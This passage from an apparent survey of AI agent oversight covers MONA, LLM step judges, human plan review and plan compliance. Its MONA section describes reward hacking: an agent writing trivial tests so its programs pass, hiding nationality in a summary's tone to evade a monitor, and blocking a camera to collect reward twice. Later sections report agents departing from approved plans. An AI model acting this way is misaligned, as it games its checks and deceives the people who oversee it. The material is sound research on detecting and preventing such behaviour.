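Even if reviewers judged every step well, ordinary reinforcement learning would add up their scores, so a step would earn credit for high scores that came after it. An agent can then learn to take an early step only because it makes a later high score easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent earns a high total through a strategy its designers wouldn't want, using at least two steps that are each necessary but not sufficient. Each step may look harmless to someone who reviews it alone.

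Their remedy, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), changes what the agent maximises. In state sᵢ, ordinary training looks for the action a with the highest value of

r(sᵢ, a) + E[ Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ], summing over the later steps j = i+1, …, T.

This is the reward now plus the expected rewards later, discounted by γ. MONA looks for the action with the highest value of

r_I(sᵢ, a) + r_A(sᵢ, a).

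Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The formula no longer includes a sum over later rewards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that the overseer already expects to be useful. HiPER, from the previous section, uses an estimate learned from the agent's own runs to credit an export with later rewards. MONA replaces that estimate with the overseer's forecast, which the overseer must not base on what the action led to.

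Farquhar and colleagues proved that this objective gives the agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards when it chooses an action. The agent could still find a multi-step hack by chance or carry one over from earlier training. It also still has an incentive to make the current step look better than it is. If the executor uploads the customer records to an outside conversion service and the reviewer approves, MONA reinforces the upload.

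### What the agents learned

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three artificial tasks. In the two that used a language model, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which earned a reward for passing those tests. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote better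 programs. A database agent that writes the script for checking its own copy could cheat in the same way.

In the second task, the agent summarised a loan application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

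The ordinarily trained agent scored above 0.4, although the monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone, describing an English applicant more negatively than a Welsh one with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change made no difference to its score.

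In the third task, an agent in a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in only one box. MONA also stopped the cheating in an agent that cheated every time at the start of training.

These results support the myopic half of the method better than the approval half. Language models rated the steps in the first two tasks, and the researchers calculated approval for the third from a policy that already behaved well, so none of the approval came from a person. In one loan experiment they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, and the results hardly changed. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality. Two of the tasks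 also lasted only two steps, far fewer than the database job.

### Would a reviewer approve the typed export?

In the export example, the plain-text file scores 2 points higher on its own. A reviewer who sees only the files and expects both to be equally useful later would therefore teach a MONA agent to export plain text.

A reviewer who has read the plan knows that an import comes next, and can prefer the typed file without seeing the import run. The reviewer's forecast doesn't have to be precise. The import is worth 8 points more after a typed export, but any difference in approval above 2 points reverses the choice. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a probability p that the next step needs the types, and that otherwise the format won't matter. The expected difference is then 8p, which is above 2 whenever p is above 25%.

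This is an easy case because the file's format is visible and many engineers have seen an import go wrong. Problems with a shared budget, such as a daily limit on requests, are harder to foresee.

Running the import first and scoring the export afterwards might help the reviewer, but it could also bring back the cheating. Farquhar and colleagues tried the equivalent in the loan task, where a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary and the quality of that decision served as approval. The cheating returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model. HPL's scores also come from running the task to the end, so using them as approval would carry the same risk.

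To make this forecast, the reviewer also has to assume that someone will finish the task. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the future reward the expert would collect from that point, so the agent is optimal when the expert is perfect. In effect, the agent chooses the best next step assuming the expert will take over. Reviewers who picture a less capable successor will approve steps that suit that successor. Yan and Lipton found a similar problem with plans, where the reviewer's answer depends on which executor they have in mind.

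A designer can reduce the foresight required of the overseer by letting the agent optimise over several steps, so that approval covers only what comes after them. If the export and import are optimised together, the import's score counts directly and nobody has to predict it. However, the agent can then learn a hack that fits within those steps. In the grid task, a longer horizon made the agent better at pushing in the box but, beyond a certain point, led it to block the camera. A range of intermediate horizons was safe even when the approval was very noisy. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, which for a tool-calling agent might be a subgoal.

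### The cost of limited foresight

MONA agents won't usually learn a good strategy that the overseer can't recognise as good in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. Overseers would have given it little approval, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

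The size of this loss depends on how much better the unforeseen strategy is, so there is no general figure for it. In the export example, the company loses 6 of the 17 available points, or about a third, if the reviewer doesn't foresee the import. Farquhar and colleagues thought the loss was too large to justify using MONA on the systems of early 2025, and recommended trying better monitoring first. They thought MONA could be useful where even rare, hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers can't rely on a monitor to catch them all.

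### Language models in place of reviewers

Recent work on tool use mostly leaves the judging of steps to language models.

Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* that training can fail badly without extra guidance. They trained two small Qwen models on 300 tool-use tasks, with positive feedback only for completing a whole interaction. The models' average scores fell from 3.5% to 0 and from 12.5% to 1.5%. Training had made the special markers that open a tool call and end a turn so probable that the outputs contained almost nothing else. The ability to use tools remained, as the first model scored 24.75% on another benchmark with a different call format, close to its 26% before training.

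Alternating this training with imitation of correct solutions to the failed tasks raised the averages to 20% and 23.25%. Hao and colleagues then added a language model's written reviews of the steps. The first model's average rose to 25.75%, but the second's fell to 19.5%. Most of the recovery therefore came from the correct solutions, and the evidence that the reviews add to it is mixed.

In *SCRIBE*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) score subgoals numerically. Their software sorts subgoals from earlier runs into several hundred groups by skill, and each group gets a rubric that lists common mistakes and their penalties. During training, a small model matches each new subgoal to a rubric, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scores the subgoal from 0 to 3. These scores make up 30% of the reward, and the final result makes up the other 70%.

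On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 33.0% before training and 51.3% after it. Having the same judge score individual steps without rubrics gave 44.6%, and the best competing method gave 48.3%. But the balance of the reward mattered enormously:

| Share of the reward from subgoal scores | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 33.3% |
| 30% | 51.3% |
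| 50% | 36.1% |
| 70% | 29.9% |

At 70%, the model was worse after training than before. The judge's scores seem useful as a supplement to the final result, but the peak is so narrow that the best setting may not carry over to other tasks.

Better execution also made it easier to tell good plans from bad ones. After training, the model completed 61.4% of tool-use subgoals, up from 46.0%. It also ranked a plan that works above one that doesn't in 75.1% of pairs, up from 68.7%, although the rewards never scored plans directly. Jiang and Ferraro argue that an unreliable executor makes good plans fail for reasons unrelated to the plan, so their results look much like those of bad plans. A person who judges plans by their results would have the same problem.

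SCRIBE would not satisfy MONA's rule about outcomes, because it adjusts the judge's scores according to how often subgoals with each score led to success on the whole task. This probably makes the scores more accurate on average, but it also makes the reward for a step depend on outcomes.

### How well the scores match human judgement

Jiang and Ferraro checked 100 of their judge's scores by hand and found no systematic disagreement, but they don't give a rate of agreement. Fan and colleagues found that labels from three leading models matched the final human labels on 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. At those rates, a model would mislabel 17 to 20 steps in a database job with 60 calls, while two people would disagree on six or seven. The annotators had seen the models' labels as they worked, which could have inflated the agreement.

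In wider tests with 20 models, Fan and colleagues found that the models tended to give positive labels and struggled to separate harmless exploration from mistakes. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can tell correct actions from incorrect ones at a single decision. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) tests its scores on runs in which people gave every step one of two labels. High accuracy on either test would not show how a model treats steps that are neither right nor wrong, such as harmless exploration.

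Judging whole runs is no easier. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, assembled 1,171 pairs of tool-using runs and asked reward models and general language models to pick the better run in each. The best, Qwen-Plus, was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 was right 84.8% of the time when judging whether an agent had properly refused a harmful request, but only 45.8% of the time on the hardest planning tasks, which is worse than guessing.

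Even these figures mostly measure agreement with other language models, which supplied the answers counted as correct. Two people independently judged 291 of the pairs and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 on planning and 0.86 on refusals (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Wang and colleagues don't report how often these two people agreed with the models' answers.

Some of the judges' mistakes would matter a great deal to a supervisor. When a user changed the request partway through, weaker judges often preferred the run that completed the original plan. If the employee decides during the migration that only customers who need a new password should get an email, such a judge could favour the run that emails everyone. Judges also rewarded unnecessary tool calls and unchanged repeats of failed calls.

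An imperfect judge can still be useful for choosing among finished attempts. Wang and colleagues had an agent make four attempts at each task in a separate benchmark. The first attempt scored 48.7% on average, and the attempt chosen by Qwen-Plus scored 55.1%. Always choosing the best attempt would have given 61.5%, so Qwen-Plus achieved about half of the possible gain. A judge's mistakes matter more in training, because the agent can learn to exploit them.

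Accuracy does fall on very long runs, though not steadily. Wang and colleagues found that it held up below about 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Language models that compare two runs side by side declined fastest, probably because they have to read both. Counting turns gives a different picture:

| Turns in the run | Language models comparing two runs | Reward models scoring one run at a time |
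|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

By this measure, both kinds of judge do best on runs of medium length, and the language models do better than the other judges on the longest ones. The shortest runs may contain harder questions, since many of them test whether the agent should have used a tool at all. The longest run in the benchmark has 64 turns, so a database job with 60 to 120 calls would be close to or beyond the longest run these judges have been tested on.

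## Reviewing the plan before the agent starts

Plan review lets a person correct an agent before it acts, when rewording a line is much easier than undoing a migration. However, a plan that reads well can still fail.

### How co-planning works

Mozannar and colleagues call this procedure co-planning. When a user gives Magentic-UI a task, the lead model first checks whether the request is clear, and sends the user a question if it isn't. It then writes a plan, and can search the web and use plans saved from earlier tasks to do so. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the component that will carry it out. The plan for making a spreadsheet of the latest research papers on computer use had two steps. A web-browsing component would find the papers, and a coding component would write the file.

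The user can edit the plan or ask for a new one. The model writes an updated version for review after each request, until the user accepts one. If the agent has to replan during the run, the new plan goes through the same review and needs the user's approval. In the database example, the employee would therefore see the second plan, which the agent wrote after the copying script crashed.

Mozannar and colleagues expected co-planning to clarify ambiguous requests, bring in the user's knowledge, make use of people's skill in fields where they plan better than agents, and let users watch the run less closely afterwards. They illustrate the value of the user's knowledge with a request to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent might plan to search Amazon, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger can change that step.

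In a study of 12 people who were new to the agent system they tested, seven edited its plans, usually to add their own preferences. Three were disappointed when the agent didn't incorporate their changes, and three found it excessive to approve a plan again after asking for the change themselves. One participant admitted to being lenient with plans because it wasn't clear to them what the system could do.

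Across three benchmarks, the median plan had two steps and the longest had nine. A two-step plan is quick to read, but it leaves almost every decision to the executor.

Mozannar and colleagues also had a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and code. The agent alone answered 30.3% correctly. With a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question, it answered 51.9% correctly. The gain can't be attributed to plan review alone, because the simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks.

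### What a full plan costs in performance

A person can review a whole plan only if the agent writes one in advance. Planning in advance might make the agent perform worse, since it has to choose later steps before seeing the results of earlier ones. Otani and colleagues tested this on about 3,000 questions from five datasets, using four language models. Most questions required a chain of queries to a database of facts, and the rest required searches of Wikipedia.

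The two designs were within four percentage points of each other in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows two typical results, followed by the largest difference in each direction.

| Model and dataset | Full plan first | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, KQA Pro | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GrailQA | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GraphQ | 74.9% | 57.7% |
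| Qwen3-235B, multi-part HotpotQA | 51.7% | 61.5% |

Planning first also used fewer input tokens, typically a half to a third as many, because the model didn't have to process the tool descriptions and history again before every call. Questions that needed longer chains of calls were harder for both designs, and in most settings neither handled them better.

Gemini did badly when it worked one step at a time, partly because it got stuck repeating calls. On GraphQ, it repeated an identical call in 35.8% of questions when working this way, and in none when it planned first. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to write out the rest of the plan leads the model to rethink its approach after a failure.

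These results depend on letting the agent replan when a tool call returns nothing useful. Many earlier studies that found full plans brittle did not allow this. If the agent can replan, a supervisor has to either approve every new plan, which means more interruptions, or review only the first.

The tasks also only involved looking up facts, so a failed query did no harm, whereas a failed import into a live database might. Otani and colleagues think that working step by step may still be better for exploratory tasks, such as finding out how an unfamiliar database is organised. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when an agent commits to a coarser, plain-language plan.

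### Choosing between two plausible plans

If a full plan takes little effort to produce, the usefulness of plan review depends mainly on how well people judge plans. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can predict which of two plans will help them more. They chose 150 maths problems and 150 trivia questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly without a plan. Four language models wrote the plans, two for each question, without revealing the answers.

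In a typical round, a participant saw a question and two plans, and picked the plan that seemed likely to produce a faster and more accurate answer, or called it a tie. The software then assigned one of the plans at random, regardless of the participant's choice. Participants followed the assigned plan one step at a time, using a calculator for maths or a Wikipedia search tool for trivia, and had three minutes to answer. The 126 participants made 5,584 comparisons and carried out plans 4,388 times.

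Nobody could try both plans for a question, because the first attempt would reveal the answer. A plan could therefore look better just because more capable people happened to receive it. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the skill of the people taking the exam at the same time. Each pairing of a question with a plan, i, has a difficulty βᵢ, and each person, j, has a skill θⱼ. In simplified form,

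P(correct first answer) = sigmoid(γᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ)),

where γᵢ sets how sharply success depends on skill. A second equation uses the same quantities to predict how long a correct answer takes. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower difficulty counts as more helpful.

Suppose γ is 1. A person with skill 1 has a 73% chance of success with a plan of difficulty 0, while a person with skill −1 has a 50% chance with an easier plan, of difficulty −1. The raw success rates make the harder plan look easier. The model can correct this because it also uses both people's results on other questions.

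Balepur and colleagues then checked how often various signals pointed to the more helpful plan. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most people preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan GPT-4o thought would help people | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| The plan a reward model scored higher (range of six) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

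No signal reached 63%, and people's preferences were barely better than chance. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because people carried out each plan only about seven times on average. The estimate of which plan was more helpful must therefore sometimes be wrong, which pulls every figure towards 50%. But a simpler test that doesn't rely on those estimates gave a similar result. People who happened to receive the plan they had picked were rarely any faster or more accurate than people who received the one they had rejected.

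People's preferences partly reflected surface features of the plans. They favoured plans with fewer steps and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Five such features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in preferences, but only about 5% of the variation in how much the plans helped with trivia and none for maths. Shorter plans did help people with trivia.

Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. Some flaws appeared only when someone used the plan. One trivia question depended on which country invented the sport that the Auckland Aces play. Most people preferred a plan that looked this up in one search, but the search tool returned an irrelevant page when someone tried it. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it succeeded. In a basketball problem, most people preferred to add up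 points for the whole season before dividing by the number of games, perhaps because the method was familiar. That plan led to the right answer 30% of the time, compared with 100% for the plan that divided first.

In 100 failed attempts to follow the least helpful plans, the most common problem was that the person or agent carried out a correct step badly. Some steps were wrong or unclear, and some people skipped steps, but checking every line for errors would have missed most of the failures. A reviewer would also have had to consider which correct steps the person or agent was likely to carry out badly.

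The people in this study carried out the plans themselves, whereas a supervisor approves a plan for an agent to carry out. But Balepur and colleagues also ran every plan with a GPT-4o agent that had similar tools. The plan people preferred was the better one for the agent 55.3% of the time in maths and 49.0% in trivia. The six reward models did worse than chance, at 35% to 43%.

Balepur and colleagues asked people which plan would help them, not which would suit an agent, so these figures don't establish how well a supervisor would judge an agent's plan. The plan that worked better for people was also better for the agent in only 57.3% of the maths problems and 62.7% of the trivia questions. A supervisor who imagines doing the task themselves could therefore approve the wrong plan for the agent.

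### Noticing and fixing a flawed plan

A supervisor more often sees a single plan and has to spot anything wrong with it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks and an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. One group could edit the agent's plans, a second could check and correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The tasks ran in a simulation and involved no real money.

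Every participant said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues scored each plan from 1 to 5, and counted a judgement as correct if the participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. The ranges below cover all four groups, except in the last column, which covers only the two groups that could edit the plan.

| Task | Score of the agent's plan | People who judged the plan correctly | Average score after editing |
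|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 11–27% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 11–21% | 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 3–10% | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set alarms | 5 | 80–97% | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book flights | 5 | 82–90% | 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 75–85% | 4.6–4.7 |

On average, each group judged 50% or 51% of the plans correctly, about the same as someone who trusted every plan would have. Being able to edit the plans didn't improve people's judgement of them.

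The scoring was strict on the credit card plan, which scored only 3 even though the agent paid the bill correctly in 78% of cases when nobody intervened. Most people who trusted that plan therefore got what they expected. In the currency task, however, 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit the plan trusted it, and it failed every time.

The flaw in the currency plan was easy to miss because the text was reasonable. The plan put the user's two transactions into one main step, but this agent performed only one action per main step, so it skipped the second. An agent that could make several calls per step might have carried out the plan correctly. The tutorial had explained the one-action rule, yet the success rate rose only to between 10% and 13% when people could edit the plan. As in Yan and Lipton's analysis of plan comparisons, the plan's quality depended on the agent executing it,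 so a reviewer had to keep that agent's limits in mind.

People also damaged good plans. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and they deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them. In the alarm task, the agent succeeded 89% to 95% of the time with its original plan and 75% to 82% of the time when people could edit it. Being able to edit had a statistically significant effect on success only in the currency and alarm tasks. If those two tasks were typical, editing would raise the success rate by about 12 percentage points for a flawed plan and lower it by about 14 for a good one, so it would improve overall success only if more than about 54% of plans were flawed. A better model should write far fewer flawed plans than that, which makes it more important that reviewers can leave a good plan alone.

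In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded 3% to 6% of the time when nobody checked its actions, and 22% to 23% when people could correct them. Reading the plan could not have revealed this problem, because the agent chose the itinerary later.

Across all six tasks, the agent's success rate was 54% with no human involvement, 53% when people checked actions, 47% when they edited plans and 56% when they did both. None of these differences was statistically significant. People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Plan quality still clearly matters, as the agent succeeded in 1.8% of cases with plans that scored 1 or 2, 59% with scores of 3 or 4, and 66.7% with a score of 5. Most of the benefit of reviewing plans would therefore come from catching the worst ones.

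### Changing one part of a plan

Reviewers might do better if they expect errors and can test parts of a plan before finishing the review. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, an unrelated team, He, Kim and colleagues (2026), gave 13 people at one research lab eight questions each, with starting plans that could contain errors. Each plan divided the work among agents for maths, coding, web search and common sense. The interface showed the plan as a graph, with arrows indicating which steps used the results of others. Participants could run single steps to see what happened.

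Everyone used two sets of tools. The basic set let them edit individual steps or send a comment that prompted the model to rewrite the whole plan. The advanced set also let them comment on a selected part to have the model rewrite only that part, and merge or split steps with the model's help.

Participants reached the right answer in 71.2% of tasks with the basic tools and 63.5% with the advanced ones. The difference is only four tasks out of 52, so it doesn't show that the advanced tools did harm, but they didn't produce the improvement the researchers expected. Participants found merging and splitting steps less tiring than doing the same work by hand. In 169 of their 178 messages, they told the model what to change, and in the other nine they described a problem for it to solve.

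Ten of the 13 participants usually inspected and cleaned up the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to guide their edits. People checked less as the sessions went on, examining intermediate results at first but later accepting output that looked plausible. The study took 70 to 171 minutes, and the participants were heavy users of language models who said they usually verify what the models produce.

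He, Kim and colleagues also tested how well a model follows a reviewer's corrections. They took 200 correct plans, damaged them to create 1,150 test cases and gave the model written instructions for undoing each change. For the maths problems, they ran the repaired plans and checked the answers.

| Repair | Correct answers when the model rewrote the whole plan | Correct answers when it rewrote only the selected part |
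|---|---|---|
| Change a step's description | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| Assign a step to another agent | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| Merge two consecutive steps | 86.0% | 85.7% |
| Add a missing step | 86.0% | 12.8% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76.0% | 2.0% |
| Average | 84.0% | 54.5% |

These results match the earlier condition for separability. Rewriting one part worked about as well as rewriting the whole plan when the correction didn't affect that part's connections to the rest, but failed when steps elsewhere also had to change. Showing the model the full plan while it rewrote only the selected part raised the average to 65.7%, well below 84.0%.

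In the database job, changing "affected customers" to "customers who need a new password" is a local correction. Adding a step that preserves the no-email field affects other steps too, because the copying step has to pass the field on and the step that lists recipients has to use it. An employee who asks for the second change should let the agent revise the whole plan, although a full rewrite can alter steps that were already right. In the experiment, the average share of other steps affected varied by type of repair and was at most 2.7%, but the employee can't know which ones changed without rereading the plan or seeing a list of changes.

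### Answering questions before there is a plan

Another option is to ask people what they want before showing them anything to approve. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, developed this idea for people who want a website but have no technical training. Their system turns a one-sentence request into a requirements document, which tells a coding agent what to build. It works as follows:

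1. A model turns the request into a tree of topics. The five main branches are the product overview, core functions, general requirements such as security, business rules and design.
2. It takes the first unresolved topic and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
3. It summarises the answers as a preference, adds this to a running record and revises the rest of the tree to fit.
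4. When every topic is resolved, a model writes the document from the record.

One person, for example, ranked three aims for a university website in this order: helping visitors find information, access to internal systems, and the university's image. Ranking three aims is much easier than writing a specification or noticing what is missing from one.

To test the method, Zhou and colleagues produced detailed requirements for 37 real websites and treated each set as what a user secretly wanted. A language model given the requirements played the user. Another model judged what share of the requirements the final document satisfied, and that share was the score.

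| Model that wrote the document | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The tree scored highest with all three models, but its margin varied widely. The paper's headline result, a 54% improvement, compares the tree with ordinary conversation for Gemini. Compared with asking no questions, the tree improved scores by 19% for Gemini and under 4% for Claude. Ordinary conversation did worse than no questions for two of the three models, so asking the user more isn't enough by itself. The tree's benefit carried over to websites that a coding agent built from the documents, which met 65.6% of the requirements with the tree and 33.8% with no questions.

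There is little evidence from real users. Zhou and colleagues hired one non-expert, who worked through 10 cases, and the documents improved as this person answered more questions. The simulated user was a rough substitute for a real one, giving the human annotators' answer on 67.7% of the test questions where they agreed with one another.

The answers can also serve as training feedback. Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions by penalising it whenever the simulated user replied "don't care". The score for its documents rose only slightly, from 52.7% to 53.6%, but reached 55.9% when the reward also depended on the hidden requirements.

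Small questions work best when the right answer to one doesn't depend on the others. Zhou and colleagues use earlier answers to change later questions, so they don't assume full independence. Carrying answers forward seems to matter more than the format of the questions. On the core functions branch, multiple-choice and ranking questions alone improved the score by 4.7%, while carrying answers forward improved it by 11.7%.

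However, the system uses each answer only for later topics and does not return to a topic it has resolved. Zhou and colleagues warn that this process may amplify an early misunderstanding. Suppose the employee first says that the new database needs only names and contact details. The employee does not realise that the no-email field matters until the system asks about email later. A system that reopened earlier topics after a conflicting answer would avoid this, but it would ask more questions.

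### What a reviewer can usefully decide

A reviewer can use a plan to say what they want and to predict whether the plan will achieve it. The case for plan review is stronger for the first use. In the database job, for instance, the employee can correct the agent's interpretation of "affected" before any email goes out. Most edits in the Magentic-UI study were of this kind.

People are much less reliable at judging whether a plan will work. Balepur and colleagues' participants could barely tell which plan would help them, and most people in the currency task trusted a plan that always failed. These studies may underestimate what an expert can do. Balepur and colleagues recruited students and people from online forums, and the currency task used crowd workers who earned an extra £0.05 for each good plan. Neither study tested engineers reviewing a migration they would have to fix if it went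 wrong.

When it matters what a plan will do, the agent can often test it first. It could run the database job on a copy of the data with the email tool switched off, then show the employee the plan, the row counts and the list of recipients. The employee would then see the forty missing records without having to predict them. A trial run takes time and isn't possible with every tool, since few outside services offer a safe copy to test on.

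The level of detail in a plan also limits what a reviewer can contribute. If a step reads only "export the records", an engineer who would have objected to plain text cannot see that the agent has chosen that format. Listing every call would include the choice, but it would be hard to find among sixty others. A better compromise is to name the few choices that later steps depend on or that nobody can undo, although the agent then has to recognise them.

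## Whether agents follow the plan that was approved

A person who approves a plan oversees the agent's actions only to the extent that the plan determines them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone approving a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument. The approval covers even less if the agent skips or reorders steps in the plan.

Developers sometimes assume that an agent will follow the plan they approved. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes earlier interviews in which developers treated the plan as a proxy for the agent's work, which let them spend less effort reviewing the code. Users' complaints suggest that this trust is sometimes misplaced. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,623 reports of agent failures from Reddit. The agent departed from an agreed plan in 763 of them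 and failed to adapt in only 35. People post about what annoys them, so these counts don't show how often either failure happens.

### Scoring a run against its plan

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness in which a language model fixes bugs in real software projects. Its standing instructions contain a plan with four phases: navigate the code to find the bug, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. Software labelled every action as one of these phases or as something else. Two researchers labelled 320 of the actions by hand, and their labels almost always matched the software's.

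Plan compliance, PC, combines three scores:

- PPC, phases covered = planned phases that appear in the run / phases in the plan
- POC, order kept = size of the largest set of phases that first appear in the planned order / phases in the plan
- PPF, no extra phases = phases in the plan / distinct phases in the plan and the run together

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

This is a geometric mean, so a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero.

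In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an agent that failed to fix a bug wrote a test at step 1, began looking through the code at step 5, edited it at step 8 and validated the edit at step 10. All four phases of the plan appear, so PPC is 1. The plan put looking through the code before writing the test, so in the plan's order the phases first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. At most three of these are in increasing order (such as 1, 8 and 10), so POC is 3/4. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, PPF is 1 and PC is 0.75^(1/3), or 0.91. If it had also run the project's existing tests, which the plan doesn't mention, PPF would be 4/5 and PC would fall to 0.84.

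An agent can depart seriously from the plan and still score high, because the formula gives every phase the same weight. If the database agent carries out all six subgoals but emails the customers before checking the copy, five of the six are still in order, so PC is (5/6)^(1/3), or 0.94. An agent that carries out all six in order and also reads some log files scores only slightly higher, at (6/7)^(1/3), or 0.95. The formula also doesn't measure what happens inside a phase, so a copying script that drops the no-email field doesn't lower the score.

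### Changing the plan

Liu and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) with the standard plan and seven variations. Under the standard plan, Devstral-small completed the phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 kept to the plan's phases but left some out or swapped them, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely in runs that fixed the bug than in runs that didn't. For the other two models, the difference could easily be due to chance, and GPT-5 mini followed the plan less closely in runs that fixed the bug.

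Every model fixed fewer bugs without a plan. The drop was large for DeepSeek-R1 but small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which still worked through much of the same sequence of steps. Some compliance therefore comes from training, because the agent would have taken the steps in the plan without being given it.

Agents generally did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. When Liu and colleagues deleted only the reproduction phase from the plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently than they had with no plan, and fixed fewer of them. Both models apparently skipped the phase because the plan left it out. An employee who approves a plan with no row count may therefore be removing a check that the agent would have made unprompted. The result is less clear for DeepSeek-R1, whose success rate fell sharply, mostly because it wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs.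 DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse when the plan omitted validation, which it tended to skip anyway.

Adding sensible phases didn't help either. One variation added an instruction to run the project's existing tests at the beginning and the end. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran such tests, and their results barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 did worse, probably because the long test output early in the run led it to work on the test environment instead of the bug. A summary phase at the end made almost no difference to any model except DeepSeek-R1, which again produced malformed calls.

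Another variation of the plan told agents to reproduce the bug after patching it. Devstral-small mostly kept reproducing the bug first, so it scored about 0.75 for order. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch as instructed. It fixed 196 bugs instead of 191, but Liu and colleagues found no difference after accounting for random variation between runs.

Repeating the standard plan every five steps was the only change that raised success for all four models, though compliance rose clearly only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues think the reminders kept agents from working on unrelated parts of the project, which would raise success without changing which phases they went through or in what order.

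Some of these models may have seen the bugs or their fixes in training. Compliance was 13% lower on average on a second, harder set of bugs that the models are less likely to have seen, but the comparison used only 31 bugs.

### Longer plans that the agent writes itself

SWE-agent's plan is short, general and familiar to most coding models. When an employee approves a plan, the agent has written it, and it is usually specific to the task. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested plans of this kind. The agents wrote a plan and then worked in the ordinary step-by-step loop, with the plan as text in their context. A program then checked whether the run contained every checkable step in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between.

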